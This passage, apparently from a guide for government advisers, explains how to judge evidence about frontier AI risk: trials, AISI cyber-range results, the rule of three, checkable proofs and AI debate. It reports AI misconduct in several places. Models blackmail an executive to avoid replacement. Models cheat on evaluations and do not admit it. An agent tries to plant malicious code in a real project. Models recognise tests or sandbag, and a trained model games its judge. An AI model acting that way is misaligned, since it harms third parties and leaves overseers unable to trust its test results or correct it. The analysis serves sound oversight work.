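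A controlled trial comes closest to measuring a system's marginal risk. Researchers randomly assign people to do a task with the system or with ordinary tools, and compare the results. In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about how to create a biological threat. The biologists who had GPT-4 as well as the internet scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy, on a ten-point scale, than those with the internet alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial did not establish whether GPT-4 helped, since a trial of that size can easily miss a moderate effect.

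Trials are also a good check on what users believe. In 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI models, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with it. Readers can learn little from either trial about the models of late 2026, because a good trial takes months to run and the company has often replaced the model by the time it is finished.

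Simulated environments let testers watch a model act over many steps without endangering anyone, but the model's behavior there may not carry over to real use. In a 2025 Anthropic study, models in a fictional company learned they were about to be replaced, and many of them tried to blackmail the executive responsible. Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, said in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the researchers had gradually closed off the models' other options, though a model could always accept being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger has stressed that the scenario does not represent normal use. The study supports the claim that these models can resort to blackmail under pressure, but it doesn't estimate how often customers should expect it.

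Two simulations can also suggest opposite conclusions about the same model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In September 2026 AISI found that, in its own simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks corrupt software that other people rely on. Both findings may be correct, because a model can improve on average while getting worse in one kind of situation. An adviser who had seen only OpenAI's tests could have wrongly told a minister that the newer model was safer in every respect.

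Incidents in real use show harm that took place outside the laboratory. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). This is good evidence that criminals are using AI, but it doesn't show what share of attacks involve AI, because victims don't report every attack and often can't tell how the attacker worked. The NCSC added that the attackers weren't exploiting new weaknesses and often used cheap, openly available models, so the rise is poor evidence for withdrawing the most advanced models.

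A lack of incidents is even weaker evidence. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attacks had not yet risen on a scale comparable to the record number of software fixes. The NCSC's announcement came about two months later, so any reassurance an official took from that report would have been short-lived.

### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

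One genuine success shows that a model can do something under the conditions of the test, but even many failures don't prove that it can't, because a better prompt, more time or another tool might have changed the result. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a newer version of the model later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

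It is easy to mistake an ability that has not been tested for one that a system lacks. After the April tests, AISI wrote that it could not "say for sure" whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems, because it had not tested the model against any. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* presented this gap in the testing as a limit of the model, stating that Mythos Preview "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks".

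Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much a run of clean results can rule out. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

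p ≈ 3/n

If testers run a system 100 times without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, according to a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three. If people then use the system 10,000 times a day, it could fail up to about 300 times a day.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures a day at 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | up to 3% | up to 300 |
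| 1,000 | up to 0.3% | up to 30 |
| 30,000 | up to 0.01% | up to 1 |

The 3% is an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower. Whether that limit is low enough depends on the decision, since 300 wrong drug doses a day would matter even if 300 badly worded emails might not.

Large tests can greatly lower the limit on the failure rate. OpenAI used more than 54,000 tasks in one simulation of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, and a test of that size with no failures would lower the limit to about 1 in 18,000. But this calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. A hundred slightly reworded versions of one question provide much less evidence than 100 different questions. The limit also doesn't apply to attackers, who deliberately search for the one request in a million that works.

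A model may complete a task without using the ability the task was meant to measure, so success doesn't always show that the model has that ability. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The models had to find hidden strings of text by exploiting security flaws, but sometimes took shortcuts or prohibited actions instead. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that all five models tested tried to cheat, and that GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%. CyberScoop quoted AISI as saying that the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked. Testers therefore have to read the record of what a model did, not just its score. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had the same problem and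 built a tool to search its old test records for cheating.

### When the score is too low or too high

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a system's best performance. They may give it better tools, clearer instructions, more attempts, or more computing power. If they make too little effort, they will underestimate the system, and a more patient criminal may get more out of it than they did.

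Test results have come to depend heavily on how much computing power the model is allowed to use. Testers measure this in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and usually set a maximum. In its April tests, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on a simulated network, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. In July 2026, AISI reported that raising such limits changed the measured ability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the field appeared to be advancing. A report that a model failed a test is therefore incomplete unless it gives the token limit.

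Strong elicitation can itself be risky. In the summer of 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs with the internet connected and the misuse filters off, explaining that a real attacker would have both advantages. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of the runs. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Some misconfigured tasks had led the agents to believe, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed.

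Scores can also be too high. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, and a model may then repeat an answer from that data instead of working it out. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The drop may be partly because the newer flaws are harder. An adviser should still give much more weight to the 39%, because it is closer to how the model would do against a flaw that nobody has seen before. Keeping questions secret, as AISI does with its biology set, reduces the problem, but outsiders can't check whether the questions are good.

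A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues examined whether models can tell, using a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent in a supposedly isolated environment had worked out who was operating it, identified the institute by name, and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline.

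A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but it could act more carefully than it does with customers. It could also hide an ability that would lead to restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeating the same test won't reveal either behaviour, so the rule of three doesn't help here.

Examining a model's internal activity can now add to what outside tests show. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found patterns of internal activity linked to the model's recognition of tests. When they suppressed these patterns, misbehaviour became more common in some cases. The model's good behaviour had therefore depended partly on recognising the test, which researchers could not have learned from its answers alone.

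Methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during testing, are less good at showing that a model is hiding nothing. In December 2025 AISI published a contest that tested ten of these methods. One team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Detectors that read the models' internal activity looked promising but missed kinds of hiding that they had not been trained to find. For now, an adviser has reason to investigate if one of these methods flags a model, but should not assume that a model is hiding nothing because it wasn't flagged.

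### The British cyber tests of 2026

AISI's tests of hacking ability are a good example because the institute published its test conditions along with the scores. It uses two main kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, it must combine many steps into a full attack.

AISI published the April results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thought would take a human about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

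Those numbers are imprecise, since three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The challenge scores also varied between evaluations. Digital Today reported that in AISI's next evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the hardest tasks and Mythos scored 68.6%. Mythos's two scores differ by more than the gap between the two models, so this evidence is too weak to rank them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes AISI's broader conclusion that the gains were not limited to one family of models, which the tests do support.

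The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects. AISI had built a route through it, and nobody was defending it. Mythos Preview already had access to the network and was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, and said it would build harder tests.

The hardest of these is Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, stresses that the range had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that no route through it had been deliberately planted.

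| | The Last Ones (April) | Zero Energy (December) |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Planted by the testers | None planted |
| Defences | Weak, no active defenders | Automated controls, no active defenders |
| Starting point | Access to the network | Extra internal access through a setup error, but no login details |
| Most successful model reported | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Full successes | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |

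GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and a technical fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

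The rule of three can also give an upper limit on the failure rate when every run succeeds, but for as few as 12 runs the exact calculation is better. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22%, so it would probably succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. That is a much firmer result than April's 3 out of 10. If another model had failed all 12 times, the same calculation would allow a success rate of up to 22%, which would do little to reassure a company whose attackers can try again.

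Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions in full. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding to attacks. The setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The models had no internet access at any point, which was safer after the summer's incident, but real attackers do have it.

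AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right for the models' ability on that network, since more effort could only have revealed more ability, but the phrase doesn't apply to real companies, where active defenders could make the success rate much lower.

The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, also tested GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the "Elite" group. The increase agrees with AISI's results on the direction of change, which gives some support for criterion validity. The unsolved challenges also show that a perfect score on one hard test doesn't mean that a model can break into everything.

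An adviser could use the December result to support these claims:

- Without its safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a small, well-secured network from a foothold, with no human help, and does so most of the time.
- It can find ways through a network that the designers did not plan. AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.
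- A few hundred dollars of model usage can be enough for an attack of this kind.
- OpenAI had good grounds for rating both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, since the result meets one of the company's criteria for that level.

The result does not support these:

- "Anyone can do this with the public version." AISI did not test the safeguards. For the same reason, the result is no evidence that they work.
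- "The model can break in from the internet." The setup error makes it impossible to separate getting in from moving around inside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.
- "A security team would not notice." There wasn't one.
- "GPT-5.6 Sol is safe." AISI said that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.
- "OpenAI's models are better at hacking than Anthropic's." AISI has not yet published results for other companies' models on Zero Energy.
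- "AI is now several times better at hacking than in April." Zero Energy is harder than The Last Ones, but AISI can't say by how much.

AISI also measures progress by how long a task would take a person. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time for the length of tasks models could complete at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimates support the claim that progress has been very fast, but each was out of date within months, so they are a poor basis for telling a minister what models will do by a given date.

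How much the gaps matter depends on what the minister is deciding. The December result is strong enough to justify urging companies to secure their networks sooner, since this also helps against human attackers. The NCSC responded the same day with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Deciding whether the public version should stay on sale requires a different test, in which the safeguards are on and skilled people try to get past them.

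## Using an AI system's answers when the expert could not have found them

AISI could score its hacking tests because it had built the networks and could see when a model had taken them over. An adviser who asks an AI system a question no specialist can answer has no known answer to compare with the reply. The reply may still be usable if somebody can check it, since checking an answer is often far easier than finding it.

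Suppose somebody wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,051. Finding them by hand takes a while. If a stranger suggests 83 and 97, one multiplication confirms that they are correct, regardless of how the stranger found them or whether the stranger is usually honest.

Few of the answers that governments want are as easy to check as that:

| Kind of answer | How people can check it | What the check leaves open |
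|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program goes through every step | Whether the proved statement means what people think it means |
| Attack on software | Run it on a copy of the target | Whether it works on other systems |
| Ordinary computer code | Run it on test cases | The cases nobody tried |
| Laboratory prediction | Do the experiment | Chance results, after weeks or years of waiting |
| Forecast | Wait for the event | Whether the forecaster was skilled or lucky |
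| Policy judgement | No agreed test | What would have happened otherwise, and whose aims count |

If an AI system reports a flaw in hospital software, it can also supply a program that exploits the flaw. A technician can run that program on a copy of the software, and if it opens the patient records, the flaw is real. Officials often want reassurance that the software has no flaws, but if the system reports this, no single run can confirm it.

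A forecast is hard to judge even after the event, because something with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Policy judgements are harder still because, as Pozniak and Sania point out, the effects of a diplomatic decision may take years to appear and rarely trace back to one choice. They suggest splitting such work into limited tasks that people can evaluate separately and then recombine. For instance, an adviser can check whether a model quoted a treaty correctly, but not whether the minister should sign it.

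### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of a certain function (the points where it equals zero), apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the proof came as 175,187 computer files containing about 17 million lines. Alpöge released no conventional paper with it.

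The files are in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People used to write such proofs by hand, and one on the densest way to stack spheres took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

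Lean breaks an argument into tiny steps. Each must follow by a fixed rule from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step fails. A patient clerk with a rulebook could make the same checks without knowing what a prime number is. So people can know that the hypothesis is true without understanding why. Checking the proof means looking at one step at a time, whereas understanding it means seeing how the steps fit together and which ideas are essential to it.

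People still have to check what the computer has proved. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily a theorem can be misstated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's whole numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would be noticed. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof would pass every computer check and establish less than its readers think.

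Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis 16 months before the proof, as part of Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have written the statement to fit the proof. The day after the proof was released, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result, noting that experts had carefully vetted the statement and that two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

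Other AI proofs have come with weaker assurances. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of the 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but an official who heard that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so. Even a faithful statement can take a lot of work to check. A reader would need to go through some 5,600 lines of definitions to know what one company's AI had proved about the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all those lines carefully.

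The next thing to check is the axioms, because a proof could include an extra assumption, by mistake or on purpose, perhaps even the Riemann Hypothesis itself. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, listed everything the main theorems depend on and found only Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein got the same result on different computers.

The checking program could be faulty too. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people then found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some worried that an AI system told to prove a theorem might exploit such a bug. Breitner has not yet seen one do so without being asked. Lean users already ran proofs through several independently written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner also wrote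 a checker, con-leche, with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof as long as standard set theory is sound. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof, as did Lean's kernel and several other checkers.

Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool built on the same family of models that had found the proof. This would be a serious conflict of interest if the evidence were Claude's opinion of its own work, but Claude only helped to run the checking programs. Other people ran those programs too, and Rubinstein published scripts that let anyone repeat the checks. Dozens of people had compiled the files by the following day.

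On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It proves the same statements, and six kernels accepted it. Understanding has still come slowly. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it is a working draft that rests on 13 unproved assumptions, for which readers have to go back to the Lean files. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that many mathematicians doubt the usefulness of proofs that nobody can fully understand.

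An adviser can rely on the proof because, in Hardwig's terms, the chain of trust ends at a check that people can run. The missing explanation still matters for follow-up questions. The adviser can tell a minister that the hypothesis is true but is badly placed to say which other problems the same ideas would solve. If an AI system had instead found a weakness in one bank's security, the minister would probably first ask which other banks had it.

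### Showing that a finding exists without revealing it

Checking an answer usually requires seeing all of it, and some answers are too dangerous to share. Zero-knowledge proofs, a technique from cryptography, avoid this problem by convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Ben holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and brings them out again. Anna then tells him whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben has excellent evidence that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

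Researchers at Google used this kind of proof in March 2026 to show that they had designed a circuit (a fixed sequence of logical operations) for a key step in breaking the cryptography behind Bitcoin with a quantum computer. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) withholds the circuit but proves that they have one of a stated size. Their program tests the secret circuit on nine thousand random inputs, and the zero-knowledge proof shows that the circuit passed.

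If a circuit passes 9,000 tests on inputs its designers could not pick, the rule of three implies that it probably fails on no more than about one input in 3,000. That error rate is low enough because the attack works even if the circuit is sometimes wrong. The researchers acknowledged that their claim revealed two facts about their method, including the type of circuit. Readers also have to trust the testing program, and the proof does not establish when anyone will build a quantum computer large enough to run the attack.

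An adviser could ask a company for a similar zero-knowledge proof when publishing the details of a finding would help attackers, as with the encryption weaknesses reported in ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Such a proof works only if a program can test the finding, so it could not show that a sanctions policy is wise.

Cryptography can also prove which model produced an answer, though not that the answer is correct. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system for doing this, which would stop a supplier from quietly substituting a cheaper model.

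### When the answer comes without a check

An adviser can ask the system to explain its answer, and the explanation may be useful. But *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that it does not necessarily describe how the system reached the answer. The paper cites a study of fact-checking in which AI explanations made people faster but also led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing.

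Zhang and colleagues recommend treating the system as a clever witness and testing the details. Their method counts a detail as evidence only if the check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the system replies. One of their examples is an old trick for checking the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B. Suppose that each has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and that a system claims the product is C. Working it out in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column r of zeros and ones, and test whether

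A(Br) = Cr

which takes about three million steps. If C is right, the two sides always match. If C is wrong, they differ at least half the time, so a wrong answer has less than one chance in a thousand of passing ten such tests.

Most claims are less convenient to check. Zhang and colleagues also consider an AI system's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 50 requirements and breaks one, a random spot check has a 2% chance of finding the problem. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 150 such checks, so going through all 50 requirements in order would be quicker. Spot checks are efficient when an error shows up in many places, but they can easily miss a single error that makes the whole claim false.

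People also make mistakes while checking. If a reviewer wrongly fails a sound item 2% of the time and rejects a claim at the first failure, a true claim has about an even chance of passing 35 checks. More checking is therefore not always better, at least if one failed check is enough to reject the claim.

Another approach is to get the answer again in a different way. Suppose two systems each get a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated and they agree, the chance that both are wrong falls to about 1%. But if most of their mistakes have a common cause, such as the same faulty paper in their training data, it may only fall to about 8%. A second model from the same company therefore provides only weak confirmation. It is better to use a different method, such as checking a model's calculation against a laboratory measurement.

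The adviser can also test the system on similar questions whose answers are already known. But people were able to answer those questions, so good results on them may not carry over to a question that people could not answer. For example, a system that is right about a hundred well-studied chemicals may do worse on a new class of them. The best test questions are therefore ones whose answers are very recent or unpublished, such as the results of experiments that a laboratory has finished but not yet released. The system can't have memorised these answers, and the questions are more like the ones people have not yet been able to answer.

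### Two systems arguing before a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person, or a weaker AI system, decides which answer is right. They hoped it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. If so, the judge would not need to know as much as the debaters. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single AI system that argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

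The best-known early results come from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a science-fiction story, and judges who could not read it had to choose between two answers to a question about it. A tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% after a debate. The figures for AI judges were 48%, 54% and 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the AI judges more accurate, but making a single adviser more persuasive made them less accurate.

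Those judges mainly lacked access to a text, and the debaters could supply the missing parts as verified quotations. A minister's expert assessing a result that no human could have found may have all the relevant documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covered tasks in which no text was hidden from the judge, including mathematics and logic. On these tasks, it found "small or no advantage" for debate over letting the judge answer alone.

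Later experiments used people who already held views on the subject. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025). Carro, Mester and colleagues analysed 507 people's judgements on little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026).

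| Human judges' accuracy | Single AI adviser | Two AI debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, before and after | 61.4% to 60.0% | 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, before and after | 51.3% to 48.8% | 41.3% to 57.6% |

Debate helped in both studies, but a single adviser did not. Still, 57.6% accuracy is not much better than guessing between two answers, and it is too low to justify basing a high-stakes decision on the result. Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% by combining the judges' separate votes and giving more weight to the confident ones, while having judges discuss the debate in a group did not improve it.

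Rahman and colleagues also found that when the single AI adviser argued for a false answer, only 49% of the judges who had started out right were still right at the end.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model would make debate much cheaper, but the results are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could have been due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4b's fell from 72% to 48%.

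In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming problems or logic puzzles and then, in a separate role, criticise the solution, while a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tested the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule. Elasky and colleagues also found that one independent critique brought most of the benefit and further rounds of argument added almost nothing, which is useful to an adviser with little time.

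Developers can also use debate in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up much better. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. But in early trials the critic learned to win almost every argument by writing at great length, and the researchers had to cap its criticisms at 150 words. An AI system can also win an argument with an official by exploiting a weakness such as tiredness.

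An adviser can get most of the benefit of debate by asking a rival company's model for its best objection to an answer and having a person check that objection. If the objection holds up, the answer was wrong or incomplete, but a failed objection is only mild evidence for the answer, because the second model may have missed a mistake.

### AI as the summariser

Advisers more often use AI to read what other people have written. *AI tools as science policy advisers* (Allegra, Tyler and colleagues, 2023) argued that AI could be excellent at sifting and summarising scientific evidence for policymakers, given proper safeguards and human involvement. This appeals to advisers because a minister may want an answer within days on a subject with thousands of papers, of which the adviser can read perhaps thirty.

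A summary is also easier to check than a new discovery, because anyone can compare it with the original. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than those in the originals. In a typical case, a trial would find that a drug *reduced* pain among its patients, and the summary would state that the drug *reduces* pain.

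Most of the models overgeneralised, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. Three of them, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

All ten models are now out of date, so those percentages are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. But the comparison between older and newer models is a reason not to assume that general progress has solved the problem. The mistake is also a problem for advice about AI because the conditions of a test already tend to be left out before the results reach the minister.

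An adviser can estimate the error rate of the system in use. If a briefing contains several hundred factual statements, the adviser can pick 60 at random and compare each with its source. If none of the 60 contains an error, then by the rule of three, probably no more than 5% of all the statements are faulty. Omissions are much harder to find, because the sample contains only what the system included. Before reading the briefing, the adviser can list the five or six studies that any specialist would expect to see, and then look for them.

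### What an adviser adds by passing an answer on

Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time on some kind of question. If an adviser relays every answer, the minister has an 80% chance of being right, the same as if the minister had asked the system directly. The adviser's agreement is no extra evidence that an answer is right, because the adviser would have agreed with a wrong answer too.

Now suppose the adviser checks each answer, catches 60% of the wrong ones, and rejects 5% of the right ones. Out of 100 answers, 80 of which are right, the adviser endorses 76 right ones and 8 wrong ones. Although the check misses 40% of the wrong answers, it roughly halves the error rate, from 20% to about 10% (8 out of 84).

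Relaying an AI system's answer without checking it can be worse than useless, because the minister may well think that someone has checked it. An answer in fluent official prose, under the name of a respected department, looks like the judgement of someone who has examined the evidence. If three departments put the question to the same model, the minister may even think that three experts agree. The adviser can help the minister tell whether the work has been done by stating which system gave the answer, who checked it and how. If nobody has checked it, the minister needs to know that before deciding, since there may still be time to ask someone who can.

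## Combining uncertain evidence and expert disagreement into one assessment

AISI's December tests showed that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a small, well-secured network that nobody was defending. A health minister would want to know something else, such as how likely it is that an AI-assisted attack will close a certain hospital's emergency department next year. An adviser can work towards that by splitting the harm into steps and estimating each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. With invented figures:

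- A criminal group that wants to attack the hospital gets a model this capable, without working safeguards: 0.5
- Given that, the group breaks in and locks the hospital's records: 0.2
- Given that, the emergency department closes for more than a day: 0.1

The risk is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

AISI's result is evidence only about the break-in, so the other two figures have to come from police, hospital managers and the record of past attacks. The last step needs the closure rate among hospitals that have been broken into. A hospital that is easy to break into probably has poor backups too, so the rate for the average hospital would be too low.

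Suppose each figure could be wrong by a factor of two. If all three are too high, the true risk is 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.125%. If all three are too low, it is 1 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, which is 64 times as high. Unrelated errors would partly cancel, so the combined error would typically be a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power √3), which gives a range of 0.3% to 3.3%. But errors with a common cause don't cancel. For example, an adviser who underestimates how fast AI is improving may set all three figures too low.

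The chain also covers only one route to the harm. Attackers might go through the hospital's software supplier instead, and the adviser would have to add that probability. Splitting a route into many steps can also mislead, because any route will look unlikely if it is described in enough detail. Ten steps at 70% each multiply to less than 3%.

Comparisons of risk are more reliable than estimates of the total risk, as American nuclear regulators learned in the 1970s. A measure that halves the chance of a break-in halves the risk on this route, whether that risk is 0.125% or 8%.

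### The reactor study of 1975

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate how likely a major reactor accident was. Earlier estimates of reactor failures had differed widely. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that General Electric put the odds of one kind of shutdown failure at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

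Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system then works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and traces it back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers had records of pumps and valves failing but none of a commercial reactor melting down, so the team used the trees to estimate the probability of a meltdown from the records of smaller failures.

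The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400, took three years, about 60 people and some four million dollars. It put the chance of a core meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, so roughly one in 100,000 to one in 4,000.
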